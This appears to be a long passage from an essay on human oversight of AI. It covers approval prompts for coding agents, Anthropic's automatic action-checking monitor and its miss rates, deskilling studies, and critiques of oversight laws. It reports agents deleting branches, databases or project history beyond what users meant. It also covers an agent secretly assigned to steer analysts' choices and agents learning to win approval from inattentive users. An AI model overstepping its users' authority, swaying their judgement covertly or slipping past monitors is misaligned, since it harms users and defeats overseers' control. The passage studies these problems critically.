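Developers who review code carefully are not necessarily careful about approval prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed a non-representative sample of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often, perhaps because heavy users hear about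 more incidents and also answer more prompts. Reviewing code cannot make up for careless approval, because the finished code may show no trace of a command that deleted customer records or exposed a password.

### An automatic check in place of the prompt

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described an alternative in which a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, because the developer can see and undo the edits using version control, software that stores earlier versions of code. The second model allows or blocks most other actions.

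This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast filter checks every action and flags doubtful ones, and a slower review decides whether to block those. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the old prompts come back.

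The model has to judge whether the user authorised an action, not just whether it would help with her task. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent found the branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

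In Anthropic's March tests, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but too readily treated the user's instructions as consent. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

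### The study with 1,053 testers

To compare the automatic check with people, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automatic check.

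People refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
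| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and the check to approve each command would have stopped 943 of them (937 + 6), or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the check stopped alone, and 76 points more than the person stopped alone.

People contributed less than even the low refusal rate of 13.6% would suggest. At that rate, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they refused only 6. Apparently, these commands were harder for people to recognise too. Participants in McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring game improved on the algorithm because they had information it lacked, but the testers had no such advantage.

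People also did worse as sessions went on. Early in a session they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused only about 5%. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. But a developer who answers 200 prompts in a session gives three-quarters of her answers after the first 50. Shorter sessions would not solve the problem, because even early on people approved about five in six dangerous commands.

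The testers were not working on their own code, which limits what the study can show about real work. They had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, and they could not know, as a project's owner would, which database holds the customers' records. A developer protecting her own work might do much better. Anthropic's 52 real cases offer some evidence for this, since some were collected because an employee had refused the action. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the study. It does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which a full comparison would need.

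Evidence from real use is more favourable to the check than this objection suggests, but it has its own problems. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

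The tester study was also limited to single commands, so it did not test whether people can tell when an agent has misunderstood the goal or adopted a bad plan. An automatic check that blocks every destructive command could still let an agent work all night on a feature that nobody wants.

### How experienced developers supervise agents

Developers who stop approving each action may still supervise their agents in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is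 stopped by the user, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have replaced approval with active monitoring, which is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have worked differently from the start.

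Interruptions also serve a different purpose from prompts. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting lets the user influence the direction of the work. It does little to protect her from an irreversible command, because she has to notice the command and react before it finishes, and the Cursor agent took only about nine seconds to delete a database.

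Interviews give a fuller picture of what developers do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers in the summer of 2025, most of them very experienced programmers. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Their oversight took four forms:

- Limits set beforehand: they wrote standing instructions for the agent, or listed files it must never delete.
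- Joint planning: they drafted a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. One wrote the most important lines of code himself and left the rest to the agent.
- Live monitoring: they watched the agent's log as it worked and stopped it if it went wrong.
- Later review: they read the changes, ran tests and asked for corrections.

The developers talked most about reviewing work later and rarely monitored agents live, probably in part because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Another reason may have been that stepping in did not work very well. One developer found that correcting an agent did not get it back on track, so she had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

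Longer tasks make live monitoring more useful but less likely. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, describes an agent that worked from ten at night until five in the morning and left him three sets of code changes to review. He could set its limits before he went to bed and check the results when he got up, but nobody watched it work.

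### Trusting the plan and the tests

The 17 developers could not read everything their agents produced, so they used shortcuts. Many treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, although an agent can depart from its plan. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although this depends on how good the tests are, and agents often write those too. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything that looked odd. When they worked with an unfamiliar programming language or library, some simply trusted the agent. One had released a feature written in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit".

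Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair, because a developer who insisted on understanding every line would lose much of the time the agent saves. But the last shortcut removes scrutiny where the developer is least able to notice a mistake. Some developers insisted on reading everything. One said he approved every line of serious software, because colleagues make decisions that rely on him knowing how it works.

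Developers seem to want agents to consult them at a few well-chosen points. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 people who use coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that get through review, and 12 about losing their understanding of the code. The survey is small, but its results fit the finding that people take plans more seriously than prompts.

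Hedwig is a coding agent that learns from its user's answers when to check in. It asks more often about files where she has repeatedly refused changes, and less often about files where she keeps approving them. Shukla and colleagues tested it only on invented histories of approvals and refusals. Given what the tester study found, the idea has an obvious weakness, because a developer who approves everything out of habit would teach the agent to ask her less, and the agent cannot easily distinguish habit from trust.

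Moving control to plans also has a weakness. *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, an article by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reports an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. Fifty analysts used Claude Code to assess an imaginary advice programme for farms. They had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two reasonable options. For each choice, the researchers secretly and randomly assigned the agent one option to argue for, without distorting the data. The analysts chose the agent's assigned option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

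Analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's case changed their minds 60% of the time if the agent disagreed with them, and 6% of the time if it agreed. Afterwards, 52% of the analysts who answered a questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Both options were reasonable, so the analysts did not necessarily make mistakes. But a developer who discusses a plan at length and then approves it may have shaped it less than she believes.

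### Does oversight make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can study them, so the person overseeing it starts to approve by habit. As she does less of the work herself, she knows less about its current state and gets less practice in the skills she needs to judge it. So her next review is worse, and by then the agent may be doing more. This is Bainbridge's irony of automation, in a setting where the overseer also has her own work to finish.

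Mitchell and colleagues also raise the risk of a feedback loop, though they do not report observing one. If a company trains or evaluates its agents on users' approval, tired users who approve whatever sounds confident would reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later versions of the agent would then be better at getting approval from people who are not paying attention.

The tester study supports the first part of the argument, since people caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. But it measured a decline within one session, which a night's sleep might reverse. Evidence of lasting damage comes mainly from studies of skill loss in other kinds of work with AI and from people's reports that supervising agents is dull. The rise in interruptions suggests that experience may make people better at some kinds of oversight, so the slogan is probably too general.

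Their proposed remedies go well beyond adding more prompts. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed earlier research and ran no experiments of their own, and the evidence for the main remedies varies a great deal:

| Remedy | What the developer would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Record her own view, or answer a question, before she approves | Experiments with AI suggestions, where it reduced overreliance but users disliked it |
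| Batch review | Review a finished unit of work instead of each action | A proposal, though it fits what the developers in the Hedwig survey wanted |
| Automatic pre-checks | Leave whatever needs no judgement to software | The tester study, for single dangerous commands |
| Planted errors | Face an occasional deliberate mistake, and take a break or retrain if she misses it | The tester study used one to measure attention, not to improve it |
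| Rotation | Alternate between supervising the agent and working without it | A proposal for agents, based on research into fatigue |

Friction is the best-supported of the remedies that keep the person in the loop, but the evidence comes from people judging single suggestions. A developer who had to answer "what would change your mind?" 200 times a day would soon answer that by habit too, so friction makes sense only for the few actions that matter most. Batch review reduces the number of decisions, but the agent has already acted by the time the developer sees the batch, so it suits only edits she can undo.

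Planted errors are the most interesting remedy, because they would show an organisation whether its reviewers are paying attention. Anthropic's study shows how to do this safely, by changing only the text of the prompt. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results against employees. People might also learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones. Mitchell and colleagues add two ideas that they mark as their own: tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, and tracking whether the agent's style changes as its user gets tired. Even less evidence supports these.

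They answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Developers have adapted in the year or so for which there are data, but much of that adaptation has been turning off approval prompts.

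Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that a tired person may not read them carefully. They add that no interface can compensate for an employer who rewards people for the number of actions they approve. This last point is their most convincing reply, because an AI company cannot fix that by improving its product.

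The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. They reply that nobody has shown this will happen, that laws already require oversight, and that an agent used by many people has to serve conflicting needs. This reply is strong for decisions about goals, since even a perfectly obedient agent cannot follow a preference its user has not formed yet. It is weaker for the kind of command in the tester study, because when nobody wants a database deleted, a person needs something to prevent the deletion rather than the final say over it.

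### Is the automatic check an interlock?

Shneiderman has always accepted interlocks, and auto mode acts as one when it stops an agent from deleting shared files. But auto mode also grants permissions that the developer used to grant herself, whereas the lock on a self-cleaning oven only prevents actions. The oven's lock depends on a temperature that anyone can look up, while auto mode depends on how a model interprets what the developer wrote. She cannot predict exactly what auto mode will block, and she may never find out what it wrongly allowed.

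It is therefore partly an interlock and partly a replacement for a human decision. Whether the replacement abandons human-centred design depends on how much control the decision gave her. In the tester study, removing the person would have let six more dangerous commands through out of 1,053. On that evidence, approving each command gave people much formal authority but very little real control, so a designer who replaces it with a better barrier takes little control away from them.

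Auto mode is compatible with human-centred design only if the developer can choose the goal, set limits the agent cannot change, judge the plan and undo the result. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. These properties are close to Shneiderman's requirements, and none of them requires the developer to approve every command.

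Claude Code provides some of this. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, a user can write rules that deny particular actions in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks. She can also write rules that make the agent ask before certain actions. Such rules are much closer to Shneiderman's interlocks than the automatic check is, because she sets them herself and does not have to guess how a model will interpret her words. She can also use a mode in which the agent plans before it edits anything, or return to manual approval, which Anthropic suggests for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

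The engineers Vorwerck interviewed use the product in roughly this way. Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Zhou uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when the agent reviews a colleague's code, he checks the review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman at Gusto verifies each action himself when he works on live systems because, he says, "you're still responsible for what happens". Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so their examples don't show how common such careful use is.

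Someone who never writes a rule and accepts every plan has less control in auto mode than these engineers do. The default setting determines what happens to such users. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. As of early December, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, unless a setting changes this. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

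The case for this default would be stronger if someone had tested how well people review plans. A 39% rejection rate shows that users engage with plans, but not that they reject the right ones. Researchers could plant a serious flaw in a plan, as Anthropic planted a dangerous command in a prompt, and count how many developers notice it. If most missed it, reviewing plans would have the same problem as reviewing commands.

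In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps. The evidence from programming may not apply to other work, because developers can run tests and restore earlier versions of their code, while a lawyer cannot take back a letter that the other side has read. A law firm that uses such an app should therefore keep having a person approve outgoing letters and payments, which are few enough for someone to read each one properly.

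## Does using an assistant weaken the skill that control needs?

A lawyer who reads every outgoing letter protects her client only if she can recognise a bad one. She learned to do that by drafting hundreds of letters herself, but now an assistant drafts them for her. If people need judgement to control an assistant, and they develop judgement through practice, then an assistant that does the work for them gradually makes them less able to control it. Bainbridge described this irony in process plants, and Mitchell and colleagues extend it to people who supervise agents.

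Each step of this argument can fail. Judging work does not always require the skill of doing it, since an editor can spot a weak argument in a book she could not have written. And when a program comments on finished work, as AI Consult does at Penda, people still get most of the practice.

People also use the word "deskilling" for three different effects:

- Loss: a partner who used to notice a missing break clause in a lease no longer does, because she has stopped drafting leases.
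- Failure to acquire: a trainee who has always had an assistant never learns to notice it.
- Disuse: the partner would notice it if she looked, but she accepts the draft without looking.

Strictly speaking, only the loss of an existing skill is deskilling. The same bad lease goes out in all three cases, but the remedies differ. The partner who didn't look at the lease can start looking immediately, the partner who has lost the skill needs to practise again, and the trainee has no earlier skill to recover.

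### Colonoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, which in late 2021 introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. After that, the appointment date determined whether the software was used. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

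Before they had the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. With the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, no better than before the doctors had it. If AI lowers unaided performance, trials that compare procedures with and without it may exaggerate its benefit.

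But the researchers did not assign doctors to use AI or go without it for the whole period, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggested that the extra workload might be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest declines, as would be expected if their early rates were high by chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each colon.

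Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors may have been using their skill less rather than losing it. Three months is a short time to lose a skill trained over decades. Disuse also better fits the suspicion of Budzyń and colleagues that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards, so they neither gained from the software nor did worse after it was removed.

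The rate for seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first. This result is less certain, because two of the seven performed fewer than 20 procedures in the last phase. Trainees might also have improved over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, which could hide a small loss of skill.

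Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their findings may differ from the Polish ones because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Perhaps AI makes people less attentive for as long as they expect its help, and the effect wears off later.

A Japanese study counts against this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers a centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so it carried out procedures with and without AI during the same period, as in Poland. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline over three years.

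*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the literature on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. This and the two later results give little reason to believe that a few months of using AI destroys an experienced doctor's skill. However, doctors at the Polish and Japanese centres still did about half of their procedures without AI, which gave them plenty of practice. The results may not apply to someone who uses an assistant for every case for ten years.

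### Programmers who learn with an assistant

There is better evidence that an assistant can prevent people from acquiring a skill, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. None of them had used it before. Half the programmers had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

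The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could easily have been chance. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI did better at every level of experience.

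The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill a programmer most needs to catch an assistant's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. This took time, and four of the 26 people without AI failed to finish the second task, whereas everyone with AI finished both.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant:

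| What people did | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
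| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no assistant. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked good questions might have learned more under any conditions. The groups were also tiny, and the highest-scoring one, at 86%, had only two people. These figures justify testing an assistant that teaches, but they don't show that one would work.

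The quiz took place straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would know months later. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses records of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Programmers whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those on the rosters of two elite contests. Among newer programmers who reached one of these contests, a shift towards those signs was associated with better performance without AI. The paper's explanation is that AI-free contests select people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it as a substitute. But nobody assigned the programmers to either habit, so it may instead be that more talented people are better at learning from AI.

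An employer may not notice whether a trainee programmer studies the code an assistant writes for her or never reads it, because she hands in much the same work either way. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data now collected on AI use capture how people apply existing skills much better than whether they form new ones. A firm could therefore see its output rise for years while fewer of its junior staff became able to check it.

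### Giving up judgement in the moment

People can stop exercising a skill from the first question they ask an assistant. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish it from sensible delegation, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking it through.

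Their three experiments at the Wharton School, with 1,372 participants in total, used short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others.

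People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80%. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Those with the chatbot were also more confident (77% against 65%), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

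The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many of the people who followed the chatbot's wrong answers would have made the same mistakes without it. More than half of the answers people gave on their own were wrong, and the chatbot made mistakes that people tend to make anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it is still large for puzzles that many of these people could have solved if they had thought about them.

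Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the broader theory behind the experiments, in which AI is a third system of thought, as influential as intuition and deliberation. The results do not depend on that theory, since the ordinary explanation that people try to save effort would predict much the same behaviour.

People can also keep making less effort after the assistant is gone. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading comprehension questions, and about half of them had AI at first. Everyone answered the last three questions without AI. The group that had started with AI solved 76% of these, and the other group solved 89%. The AI group also skipped more questions. People don't lose the ability to read during a single experiment, so they had probably become less willing to try.

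The main evidence on everyday work is a survey from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used AI. Workers who trusted the AI more tended to report less critical thinking about its output, while those more confident in their own skills tended to report more, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025).

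The survey measured how much effort people said they put in, not how well they thought. A lawyer who checks a draft in half the time may report less effort and still catch every mistake. It is also unclear whether trust made people think less, or whether people trusted the AI on tasks that needed little thought. Microsoft Research says that workers may review outputs less critically when they consider a task low-stakes. This is often a sensible use of time, but routine tasks also give people much of the practice they need for difficult ones.

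### Which skills can safely lapse?

People have given up many skills to machines without much harm. Maes was content never to repair her own car, and few accountants miss doing long division by hand. A person can safely let a skill lapse if she doesn't need it to catch the machine's errors or to carry on when the machine fails.

By this test, programmers can forget much of the syntax (the exact wording of commands). Shen and Tamkin left it out of their quiz because anyone can correct syntax errors with a quick search. But programmers still need to remember how to debug, unless something else reliably finds the assistant's mistakes.

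The colonoscopists are a harder case. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals, in which detection rose with the software whatever the doctor's skill. A hospital can usually postpone a routine colonoscopy if the software breaks down, so the doctor does not need to be skilled at spotting adenomas unaided to cover breakdowns. But if the software misses an adenoma, she may be the only one who could notice it. She could do without the skill only if the software missed almost nothing that she would have seen.

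Pilots need their skill both to notice when the autopilot is wrong and to take over when it fails, because they cannot postpone a landing. The lawyer has time to find help if her assistant stops working, but she still has to recognise when it gives her a wrong notice period.

A firm can manage with only a few people who can do the work unaided. The danger is that it relies on experts who trained before assistants existed and does not train anyone to replace them. New staff never learning a skill is therefore more serious in the long run than one partner losing it, because retraining the partner is easier than training a profession in which nobody can teach the skill.

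### Remedies and their results

The remedy with the clearest experimental result addresses disuse. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants without these incentives. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had not become suspicious of everything.

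The improvement was partial. Even with pay and feedback, people solved 46% of puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64% when they had no chatbot. The experiment combined the two measures, so we can't tell whether the money or the feedback mattered more. Feedback is harder to provide at work, where a mistake in a contract may not be discovered for years. Planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, could provide some feedback if reviewers learned which ones they had missed.

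Another approach is to make help slightly harder to get. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with help available on request, then without it again. When help was easier to get, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse in the final phase. This suggests that a small obstacle could protect learning. But people who struggle with puzzles are also more likely to ask for help, so the requests may not have caused all of the difference.

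Some companies offer assistants that explain as they work or hold back the answer. Anthropic mentions Claude Code's Learning and Explanatory modes and ChatGPT's Study Mode. Shen and Tamkin's participants used an ordinary assistant, so the results support the idea behind these modes but do not test the modes themselves. A direct test would randomly assign learners to an assistant that answers only questions about concepts or to one that writes code, then compare what they could do alone several months later.

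Regular unaided practice has the longest history of the remedies for skill loss. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* notes that airline pilots are encouraged to fly by hand occasionally to keep their skills. For AI assistants, the colonoscopy studies offer only indirect evidence. Doctors in both Poland and Japan regularly worked without AI, but detection fell in Poland and held up in Japan. Neither study compared doctors who had more unaided practice with doctors who had less, so the studies don't show how much is enough.

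Working unaided can also show whether a skill has faded. A lawyer could review one contract a month without her assistant and compare her list of problems with a colleague's. If she begins to miss clauses that she used to catch, the comparison will show her this before a client notices.

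## Should a person keep the final say when the AI decides better?

A lawyer can keep all her skill by practising on a contract every month and still find fewer risky clauses than her AI assistant. If the same is true of doctors, giving them the final say harms some of their patients. Suppose an AI reads a hospital's scans and radiologists can overrule it but, like the insurance reviewer, they add more errors than they correct. As a result, the hospital misses eight more of every 1,000 cancers than the AI would miss alone.

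In a hypothetical hospital, eight more patients would have had treatment if radiologists had not checked the AI's decisions. The hospital would return a new scanner that missed eight more cancers per thousand than the old one, and it is hard to see why it should judge a rule about human control more leniently. The radiologists acted in good faith, but the hospital chose the rule and could have counted the results. In most real experiments that tested people and AI both separately and together, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

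Many American judges see an algorithm's estimate of how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and kept them in jail to await trial. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Judges may know things that the score leaves out, but that seems unlikely to explain the racial difference.

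Shneiderman accepts part of this challenge, since he warns against excessive human control and wants interlocks to prevent deadly mistakes. One of his examples is Positive Train Control, which keeps train drivers from taking curves too fast. But everyone knows in advance that a train must slow down for a curve. When a doctor disagrees with an AI that is usually right, nobody knows at that moment whether the AI is wrong this time. An interlock that always enforced the AI's decision would block the doctor's good corrections along with her bad ones.

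### Green's case against oversight rules

Green mainly criticises laws that rely on human oversight to make government algorithms safe. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect of them. An agency can avoid a rule about "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Officials with real discretion often use it badly, and none of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely.

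Green also argues that rules requiring human oversight do harm, because they make people comfortable with systems that nobody should use. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score cannot improve sentences without changing them, and if it does change them, the judge's discretion has not removed the errors and biases that worried the court.

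In Detroit, police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation and said facial recognition had not failed. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use the system.

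Most of Green's evidence that people are bad reviewers comes from older tools that produced a score or a match. It also includes a counterexample, in which staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. His second argument is that even perfect reviewers would make an unjust surveillance system look more respectable. This is a serious objection to facial recognition in policing, but it matters less for an assistant that a lawyer has chosen to help with her own contracts.

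### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a name to the position the Detroit officers were in. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame for a system she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. It began with a clogged pipe that managers had known about for weeks while they kept the reactor running. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles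 Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found problems throughout the system, but it too wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The safety driver's job was to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency, which is the kind of vigilance that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter. The Straits Times mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object.

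Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made mistakes, but she objects to accounts that leave out the mistakes other people made. A few famous accidents show that giving someone the final say can shift blame to them without giving them much power, though they can't show how often the wrong person is blamed. A developer who answers an uninformative approval prompt is in a similar position.

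### Responsibility and appeals

Somebody must answer for each decision and a computer cannot, which is a common argument for giving a person the final say. But the person who answers need not have decided the case. The maker of a pacemaker answers for its faults, although no doctor approves each heartbeat. Likewise, the medical director who brought in an AI to read scans could answer for the cancers it misses, together with the company that sold it. The director saw the test results, decided which patients the AI would serve and can withdraw it, and so has far more control than a radiologist with a few seconds for each scan.

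The need to hold someone accountable is a good reason for people to decide whether to use an AI system and within what limits. It is a good reason for them to make each decision themselves only if they have the time and knowledge to do so, as a lawyer does when she reads the cases she cites.

The people affected must also be able to contest a decision. Suppose a bank's program refuses a woman a loan because it has mistaken a closed account for an unpaid debt. She needs to know what counted against her and have access to someone who can change the result. That person has to act only when an applicant objects. Reviewers are likely to do better on appeals than in routine checking, because the applicant brings facts that the program did not have. Participants in McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring game beat the algorithm for the same reason.

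Green objects that a person who relies on an appeal must first suffer the harm, then know that she can complain, then find the means to do so, and that the remedy may be slow. The bank could reduce the harm by telling her why it intends to refuse the loan and waiting a week before it does. An appeal can't undo a wrong operation, so people need a chance to object to irreversible decisions before anyone acts. With that addition, the right to contest a decision supports giving a person the final say on appeals, but not having a person decide every loan.

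### Choices among values

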